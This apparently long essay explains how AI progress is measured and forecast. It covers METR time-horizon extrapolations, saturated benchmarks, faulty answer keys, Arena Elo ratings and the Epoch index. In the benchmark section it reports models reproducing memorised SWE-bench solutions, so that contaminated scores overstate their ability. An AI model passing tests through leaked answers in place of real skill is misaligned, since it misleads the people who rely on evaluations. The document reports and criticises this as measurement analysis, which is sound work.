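A mistake in the starting point has a limited effect. If the model's true horizon was 8 hours instead of 16, every date in the table, whether for a working week or a working year, would be later by one doubling time, which is 7 or 3.6 months depending on the trend used. If it was 32 hours, every date would be earlier by the same amount.

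An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead you forecast, as the last column shows. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings. A 10% error in the doubling time, the upper limit in the reanalysis, would take 12 doublings to shift a date by that much, and 12 doublings from 16 hours is more than 30 years of work. The errors that ErnestScribbler could test therefore have little effect on a forecast of a one-month horizon, but the choice between the seven-month and 3.6-month trends has a large one.

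The newest models alone are a weak basis for that choice, because measurement errors distort a trend more over a short period. Suppose the true doubling time is 3.6 months, and the first and last horizons in a series could each be off by a factor of two. Six months of progress is 1.7 doublings, and the two errors together could add or subtract two doublings. The measured doubling time could be as short as 1.6 months, or the horizon could appear to shrink. Over six years with a true doubling time of seven months, the same errors would give a measured doubling time between 5.9 and 8.7 months.

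The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's uncertainty intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) overlap substantially, even though it describes Sonnet as obviously more capable. With so much uncertainty, the slope between neighboring points is a poor guide to the future.

### Curves that agree about the past

All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. The doubling time could instead get shorter with each doubling, making growth faster than exponential, or get longer as the horizon approaches a ceiling, producing an S-shaped curve.

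METR compared how well three kinds of curve fitted data from models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than either a straight line, which would add the same number of hours each year, or a hyperbola, which rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite on a particular date. This is good evidence about those six years, but the comparison ended before most of the models that made growth look faster were released.

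METR rejects the S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that fitting one would be hopeless at this stage, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential and small changes in the data would put the ceiling in wildly different places. The standard S-curve shows why:

growth rate = r(1 − H/K)

Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 hours. When the horizon reaches 16 hours, a tenth of the ceiling, its growth rate is only 10% lower than at the start, and the horizon is only 10% below where an unlimited exponential would be. METR's interval for Claude Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is too wide to reveal a 10% difference. Yet the exponential would pass a working month (about 167 hours) about 3.4 doublings later, while the logistic curve would never reach it.

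Growth that is slightly faster than exponential is just as hard to spot. In the next table, growth starts from 16 hours, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling is 10% shorter or 10% longer than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a working month | Months to a working year | Months to ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 11 | 19 | 24 |
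| The same time | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| 10% more time than the last | 14 | 34 | 60 |

The three assumptions give dates only three months apart for reaching a horizon of one working month, but three years apart for a horizon of ten working years. In the top row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months.

Kwa describes the same problem in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. One of its parameters, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and there is little data for choosing its value. Kwa says in his METR note that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder, an AI that could take over coding from people, to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

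Moss's four curves in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* are similar for the past but give very different forecasts. Results from more models of the same kind would help only slowly in choosing between them, because the curves diverge mostly at task lengths beyond those METR tests.

There is a good argument that growth in AI time horizons must eventually become faster than exponential. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on its time horizon, and, as Kwa notes, a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. The argument assumes that such an AI will exist, and it doesn't show when the faster growth would begin.

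METR's trend line could also curve upward while AI improves at the same rate as before, because METR measures tasks by how long one person working alone would take. Cunningham suggests using the time a large team would take instead. The two times were nearly the same on METR's earlier tasks but can differ greatly on projects that are easy to divide. Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence that if team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons in solo time should have started growing faster than exponentially in early 2026.

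Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising with length as steadily on longer tasks as it does on most of METR's. If difficulty is flat between, say, 50 and 500 hours, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, a modest improvement in AI would carry the horizon across that range very quickly. If difficulty rises steeply there, progress would appear to slow down.

It is an assumption that the trend will stay exponential indefinitely, and also that it will soon level off. A forecast one or two doublings ahead doesn't depend much on which assumption is right, but a forecast ten doublings ahead depends almost entirely on it.

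### A date for a horizon is not a date for automation

People often treat the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon as the date when it can do a month of anyone's job. Witkin describes screenshots of METR's graph spreading on X with the suggestion, often stated outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would leave out the work that METR's tasks don't cover. Kwa gives the example of making coffee in the real world, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes.

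In February 2026, Kwa published a simple forecasting model with eight parameters, listed in METR's *Notes*. It predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, two years after his date for a one-month horizon. That prediction requires assumptions about how automation affects research as well as a forecast of what AI can do.

According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. If this training explains much of the faster trend, there is less reason to expect the same rate of progress in work that is hard to check.

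METR's November update included some work of this kind. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest models had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. But you can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal descriptions, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

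Forecasters who want a date for automation can extend other trends instead. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their milestone was the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extending the increase in output that staff working on AI attribute to using it gave mid-2028. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and a version of the group's full forecasting model gave February 2027. These methods at least forecast automation itself, but they all rely on data from a short period, and most of the simple ones assume that the recent trend will continue.

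### How past forecasts turned out

Time horizons have grown faster than METR's seven-month doubling trend predicted. Kwa noted in January 2026 that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, whereas a seven-month doubling time predicts 2.4-fold growth. The best model in that paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 3.2 hours a year later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its interval was 5.3 hours. The two models were tested on different versions of the task suite, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

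METR's original paper said that progress since 2024 might be faster, though the difference could be noise. In April 2025 Kwa guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that a computer can score, while horizons on more realistic work would keep doubling every seven months. The guess about well-defined tasks has held up very well, but the one about realistic work is much harder to check, for the reasons Putz gives.

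Some forecasts from the same period overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, according to METR's point estimate, so GPT-5's result did not mark the start of a plateau.

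Cotra made the opposite mistake in January 2026. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. The next month, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. This didn't disprove the forecast, but the horizon now had to double only once in more than ten months to reach 24 hours, and Cotra no longer found the forecast plausible.

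Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of 2026. At METR's later rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would reach about 96 hours by the end of December. That is close to the new guess, but it is an extrapolation, not a measurement. The conversion from index scores that Naam criticizes put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. If that is even roughly right, the 50% horizon had passed Cotra's original forecast months early.

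The accuracy of *AI 2027* depends on which prediction you check. It predicted that horizons would double much faster than every seven months, and on METR's tasks they have. Naam's ratios allow a rough test of the level it predicted. The horizon in *AI 2027* is 111 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, compared with 33 times for the converted horizon of the models OpenAI's staff were using and 133 times for that of the best model on September 1. If all three ratios use about the same internal horizon, *AI 2027* was about three times too high for the models staff were using and about a sixth too low for the best model.

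A threefold error is less than two doublings, or about six months at the recent rate. *AI 2027* therefore looks fairly good as a forecast of benchmark results, but it was too high by a factor of more than 100 as a forecast of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff hand to AI.

On one measure, AI progress is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part of this speedup due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speedup by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. Their calculation depends heavily on that one assessment, much of which is redacted.

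## Saturated benchmarks and claims of human-level performance

Unlike a time horizon, a percentage score has a maximum. Lee uses MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers subjects from genetics to international law, to show what happens near that maximum. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. By then the best models' scores were so close that the differences could be noise, and AI companies had stopped reporting MMLU results.

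People draw two opposite conclusions from a saturated benchmark like this, and neither follows. Some think a high score proves that AI has mastered the ability the test is named after, in this case language understanding. Others notice that OpenAI's score rose by only about two points a year after 2023 and conclude that progress has stalled.

### Why scores flatten near the top

Going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark halves the errors, from ten in every hundred questions to five, even though the gain looks small. The odds of a correct answer rise from 9:1 to 19:1, about the same proportional increase as going from 50% to 68%.

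Mistakes in the answer key lower the maximum score, just as impossible tasks do. If 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. The table shows a hypothetical model improving on such a test. At each step, its odds of correctly answering a question whose key is right quadruple.

| Step | Correct on sound questions | Score on the whole test | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 9.5% | |
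| 1 | 31% | 29.2% | 19.7 points |
| 2 | 64% | 60.8% | 31.6 points |
| 3 | 88% | 83.3% | 22.5 points |
| 4 | 96.6% | 91.8% | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 2.4 points |

In the last step the model eliminates about three quarters of its remaining mistakes, but its score rises by only 2.4 points. Real models don't improve this evenly, and a model that had stopped improving would also produce a flat line. You need a harder test to tell whether the model has stopped improving or the current test is too easy to show its progress.

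Scores can also bunch together far below the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this stagnation and point out that a new kind of model may end it. They reserve "saturation" for cases where the top models are statistically alike and also close to the highest score the test seems to allow. To measure how tightly models bunch together, they compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

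saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high.

The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. If the top-ranked model scores 92% on a 500-question test and the fifth-ranked scores 87%, their method gives a saturation index of 0.74, which is high, while counting all 500 questions gives 0.001, which is very low. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than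 the total.

A high score doesn't prove mastery, even on simple questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and on average these models got all four right in only 85.8% of groups.

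Most of that drop comes from multiplying the chances of success on each question. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each question has an 89% chance of getting four right in a row. Kelly and colleagues also picked questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But errors compound in the same way when a model does a job with many easy steps.

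### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Lee puts the practical maximum score on MMLU at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Gema and colleagues estimated that error rate in *Are We Done with MMLU?* after rechecking 5,700 questions. The rate varied by subject, and more than half of the virology questions they checked contained errors.

GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% means that it got about 96.5% of the sound questions right if it never matched a wrong answer in the key, but only 89.5% if it matched every one. A model might match a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, or because the test was in its training data, which is called contamination. A score above the practical maximum can therefore be a sign of contamination.

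Both problems led OpenAI to abandon a test it had helped create. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI and a team of engineers selected in 2024 because they seemed fair. The model gets the code and a description of a problem, then has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, couldn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

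Most of these faults made the hidden tests reject correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that solved every fair problem and no faulty ones would score about 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which OpenAI described as a slowdown. That rise closed about a quarter of the gap to 100%, but more than two thirds of the gap to 83.6%, which would be rapid progress.

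But some of the gain may have come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a setting that appears in the software's later release notes but not in the problem description. It's hard to say whether the six-point rise understates or overstates the improvement in programming.

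To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact code change, including the line numbers. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions hadn't revealed too much.

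This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score. In February 2026 it stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

Keeping the questions secret should prevent this kind of leak, but it may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but they had only four private ones, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

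### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to replace tests like MMLU. Its 2,500 questions come from nearly 1,000 experts in over a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Others require long mathematical arguments, but every question has a short answer that a computer can check.

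In early 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, reported a best score of about 8% on its benchmark. GPT-5 scored 25.3% later that year, and in April 2026 Lee gave the leading score as 44.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

The low starting point was partly deliberate. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium explain that contributors had to try each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. The paper warns that small changes near zero are therefore weak evidence of progress. But this filter doesn't explain the later gains, since DeepSeek R1 wasn't used in the filtering and still scored only 8.5% on the questions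 without images.

Tools are a bigger problem for the comparison. Fable 5.2 had them and the models in the original paper didn't, so the rise from 8% to 74.2% reflects both better models and access to tools. Scale AI finalized the 2,500 questions in April 2025, after removing those that models could easily answer by searching the web. But the questions and answers have been public since then, so a model with a search tool may be able to find them.

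Even which system holds the record can depend on whether tools are counted. *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes other leaderboards for leaving out systems that use them. It adds that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong answer when asked for the best score. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In July 2025, xAI claimed that a version of Grok 4 had done so with tools, on the text-only questions. By Lee's figure, no model had passed 50% nine months later.

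Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, along with up-to-date scientific knowledge. They added that a high score alone would not suggest that AI could do research independently or had reached artificial general intelligence. Despite the test's name, they described it as far from the last benchmark for AI.

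Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has a large share of disputed questions, and its filter, which let through questions that models failed, may be one reason. If a question's official answer was wrong, a model's correct answer was counted as a failure, so the question passed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong official answer, almost all of those 3,500 would pass the filter and make up about 27% of the questions reviewers received. The reviewers then had to judge whether each question met the guidelines, but didn't have to check the whole solution.

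Several groups have since tried to count the faults:

- The creators' own final audit, on a sample of 200 questions, led to an estimated 15.4% rate of expert disagreement.
- The research organization FutureHouse reported in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The creators then had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. Counting every question that even one expert disputed raised this to 25%.
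- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of reasoning in physics, found that 16 of 99 questions had an answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689.

Some of the revised questions had the right answer but a flawed explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the last result doesn't mean that only 27% of HLE is sound. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions produced nearly all of the overall gain, they would make up roughly a quarter of the test. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes its own models, and they used AI to help find faults and suggest repairs. Human experts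 made the final decisions, but some of the revised answers may still have moved toward the answers models tend to give.

If the official answers to 15.4% of the questions are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% could mean that it got 88% of the other questions right. This is only a rough guide, because experts can disagree about a correct answer. Still, the best models were getting close to the practical maximum.

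The creators had prepared for this by promising an updated version, HLE-Rolling, that researchers could move to once faulty questions began to limit scores. They have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, most likely because of the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, which models answer without tools. The firm now uses HLE-Diamond in place of the original HLE in its index, and in October 2026 it measured Claude Opus 5.5's score at 68%. That score and Fable 5.2's 74.2% come from different questions under different rules, so the gap doesn't show which model knows more.

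### Human-level compared with whom

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has no human baseline. Nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects, so the "expert" in comparisons with AI is a thousand people, each answering the questions they wrote. A model could know more than any one person across the whole test and still score well below that combined group.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, gives two very different human scores. Ordinary online workers got 34.5% of the questions right. The paper estimates that experts would get about 89.8%, based on what the top 5% of candidates score in real exams, with educated guesses where there was no data. GPT-3 beat the online workers in 2020. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts, with 90.0%, which is 0.2 points above an estimate that was partly guesswork.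 AI therefore reached human level on MMLU in either 2020 or 2023, depending on which group it is compared with.

GPQA, written by a team that Rein led, is a set of graduate-level science questions. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, the test's best-checked subset, from its index in September because models had saturated it. "Better than a PhD" is a fair description of those results only if it refers to answering exam questions, since people spend most of a PhD on other things.

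GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, is the best-known example of a badly chosen comparison. When OpenAI launched the model in 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) found that this percentile seemed to be based on people who took the exam in February. Many February test takers failed the previous July, so as a group they tend to score lower than test takers overall. Martínez also compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups.

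| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | |
| July test takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers. Compared with people who went on to become lawyers, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor at the essays, the part of the exam most like legal work. Martínez also questioned how OpenAI's collaborators had marked those essays, so even GPT-4's score of 298 may be too high. That score is still enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, a remarkable result even without the percentile.

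The 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest was a much better comparison. University teams of three had five hours to solve 12 new problems, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 while the best human team solved 11. The contestants were among the world's best student programmers and badly wanted to win. The resources were less equal, because each team shares one computer while an AI system can work on many problems at once. The result is good evidence that AI can beat the best students at contest programming. Kelly and colleagues mention Google's gold-medal performance at the same event but point out that such models can still fail at simple tasks such as counting mugs.

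### What a run of saturated tests shows

Despite these faults, saturation can still be evidence of real ability. Wrong answer keys usually hold scores down, so they can't explain why scores keep rising. Contamination can raise scores on an old test, but it is a poor explanation for high scores on new problems like those in the programming contest. Akhtar and colleagues also note that when a test validly measures a clearly defined ability, saturation can mean that models have learned to do the task.

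The strongest evidence comes from comparing several tests. HLE was created because models had saturated MMLU, and its questions were chosen because the best models of the time couldn't answer them. MMLU scores have barely moved since 2024, while the best HLE score rose from about 8% to 74.2% over roughly the same period. Even if tools account for a good part of that rise, someone watching only MMLU would have missed a large improvement in answering hard academic questions.

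Doing well on a series of benchmarks is much better evidence of progress than doing well on one. But MMLU, GPQA and HLE all use questions with short, known answers, so high scores on them mostly show progress at that kind of test. Developers also have good reason to train their models for whichever test is currently famous. Nor do the scores show how fast models improved, because a one-point gain on MMLU doesn't represent the same amount of progress as a one-point gain on HLE. Putting them on one scale requires a composite index.

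## Elo-style ratings and composite indexes

You can compare AI models without a fixed test, and so without a maximum score, by having them compete in pairs. Chess has rated players in this way for decades, using a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, and AI leaderboards use much the same mathematics. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins, counting a draw as half a win, is

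expected share = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating lead | Expected share of wins | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 35 points | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 points | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 points | 91% | 10 to 1 |

First place can therefore mean very little. If the leader is 10 points ahead, the runner-up should still win almost 49 of every 100 contests between them. People would have to cast about 4,600 votes comparing the two models directly before the 95% confidence interval for that lead excluded zero. For a 35-point lead, they would need about 380.

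A rating also has meaning only relative to other ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings. A model rated 1,500 should beat one rated 1,400 about 64% of the time, and that is all the two ratings show. It is wrong to call the first model about 7% more capable, because subtracting 1,000 from both ratings would change that figure to 25%.

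Ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable, because a model rated 1,450 for web design and one rated 1,400 for general chat faced different opponents and different requests. Even on one leaderboard, a rating of 1,450 this year may not mean what it did last year, because users may be asking for different things and the operators may have moved the scale's zero point.

### The leaderboard that began as Chatbot Arena

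The best-known ratings of AI models come from a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Chatbot Arena later took the name LMArena and became a company in 2025. In January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion.

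The votes measure which answer visitors prefer, and that isn't always the correct one. Nobody checks the answers, and someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may miss a mistake stated confidently.

A small gap on the leaderboard can also mean a big difference for someone with difficult work, because many requests are easy enough for any leading model. Suppose one model beats another on 90% of hard requests and half of the rest, and hard requests make up a tenth of the total. It wins 54% overall, which is a lead of about 28 Elo points. On the hard requests alone, its lead would be about 380 points.

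Presentation affects the votes too. Voters tend to prefer answers that are longer or have more headings, lists and bold text. In August 2024 the operators introduced style control, which estimates this effect along with the ratings:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ × (difference in style)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models and γ is how much voters reward the difference in style. The full version has a separate γ for each style feature, and length mattered most. With style control, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, so the adjustment can take away credit a model deserves. It also doesn't correct for flattery, which can't be measured by counting headings.

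The operators also introduced tied ranks, where a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. If the top model's interval runs from 1,445 to 1,455 and the next one's from 1,437 to 1,449, they share first place. Another model with an interval from 1,425 to 1,435 ranks third. The rule stops people from making too much of tiny leads, but overlapping intervals don't prove that models sharing a rank are equal.

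In April 2025, Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. The rating was for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and it came 32nd when the leaderboard's operators tested it. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their own policy.

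Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. A few companies could try many variants before a release and withdraw the scores they didn't like.

Some of the advantage from testing many variants and publishing the best one is luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the best will look about 10 points better than it is. New votes after the release would correct that. But if the variants really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing the best gains about 40 points, and more votes won't remove that gain. Readers would then be comparing the best of one company's 27 attempts with another company's only attempt.

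Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Companies can use this data to train models on the kinds of request that voters make. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes experiments in which even limited extra data improved results on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, by up to 112%. This is a relative gain, which would raise a win rate of 20% to about 42%, not a gain of 112 rating points.

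The operators replied that they invited every developer to test more models, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to test more than others. They also objected that an AI model, not the site's voters, grades ArenaHard. The second point is valid, because it means nobody can convert the 112% into places on the leaderboard. The first defends how the operators treated companies, but it doesn't help readers who see a rating and don't know how many variants were tested before it.

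### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Composite indexes combine tests that have right answers, so they don't depend on voters' tastes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) used 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI. It leaves out Elo-style ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. The method is a form of item-response theory and uses the same S-shaped curve as METR's time horizon:

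score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch's software looks for the values of all three that best match all the recorded scores. Two models can be compared even if one was tested only on MMLU and the other only on Humanity's Last Exam, because the scores of models tested on both can connect them. In practice, Epoch requires scores on at least four benchmarks for each model.

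Epoch AI chose the ECI scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and says that a value means nothing in isolation. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 therefore doesn't make it 11% more capable than GPT-5. A value has to be converted back into test results to show what it means in practice. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scored 78% on a mock AIME, a US school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath.

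A model's ECI can change slightly even when nobody has tested it again, because Epoch recalculates every value when new results arrive. A specialized model can also get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. Epoch warns that developers may train models to do well on particular benchmarks and may report only their best results. It runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which helps more with selective reporting than with training aimed at benchmarks.

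Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a page of forum comments, quotes an AECI of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for an unreleased Anthropic model. AECI and Epoch's ECI are different indexes, so comparing the 179.4 directly with GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 would misleadingly suggest a huge lead for Anthropic. On ECI, Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, was two points behind Astra.

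### Whether capability has a natural unit

Epoch says a 10-point rise in ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Whether it is depends partly on the curve that the formula uses to relate a model's capability to its benchmark score. Take three models that score 20%, 50% and 90% on the same benchmark. With Epoch's curve, the gap in estimated capability between the second and third models is 1.6 times the gap between the first and second. With a lopsided curve that leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly, the two gaps are about equal. With the mirror image of that curve, the gap between the second and third models is 2.2 times the other gap. All three curves rank the models in the same order, and the three scores aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

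Results from many benchmarks can narrow the choice of curve, but only if you assume that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, which Gregory Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, Lewis argues, the scores can be used to rank models by capability but not to measure the gaps between them. Lewis admits that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

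Lewis's main objection applies to every measure of AI capability. Even a perfect measure of how well a model answers math questions would not measure mathematical ability, just as sprint times don't measure how good someone is at football. Faster players tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better. Elo-style ratings have the same limit. Few people would call the best chess programs infinitely better at chess than humans, even though the programs essentially never lose to them.

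ECI and METR's time horizon show much the same progress on different scales. ECI has risen in something close to a straight line, while the time horizon has grown exponentially, but Epoch AI says that when it launched ECI, a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of the time horizon. It would therefore be a misreading to use ECI as proof that progress is merely steady, or the time horizon as proof that it is explosive.

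Treating hours as the natural unit leads to odd results. Lewis points out that the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would then be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

Lewis also questions whether AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures, including ECI and the time horizon, at around the time that reasoning models appeared, but cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speedup. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks also appeared in 2024, mostly in math, coding and reasoning, and that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite has a similar shift, from very short tasks to longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. If so, the agreement between ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence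 of a speedup than it looks, because the same distortion could affect both.

There are some good replies to Lewis. Early thermometers disagreed too, as Lewis mentions, and scientists improved them by comparing them with one another and developing better theories. Many comparisons don't need natural units, including ranking models and using an index to predict how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken. A distortion at one point on the scale should also affect every company's models as they reach that point, so it can't easily explain why one company sped up and another didn't.

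Lewis's argument is therefore a strong objection to calling a model "twice as capable", but a weaker one to the claim that progress has sped up. The ratio between two rates of growth stays the same if you move the zero point or change every unit by the same factor, but changes if you stretch only one part of the scale.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic depends on a ratio of this kind. Only part of the evidence was public, so much of what follows comes from summaries of the report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

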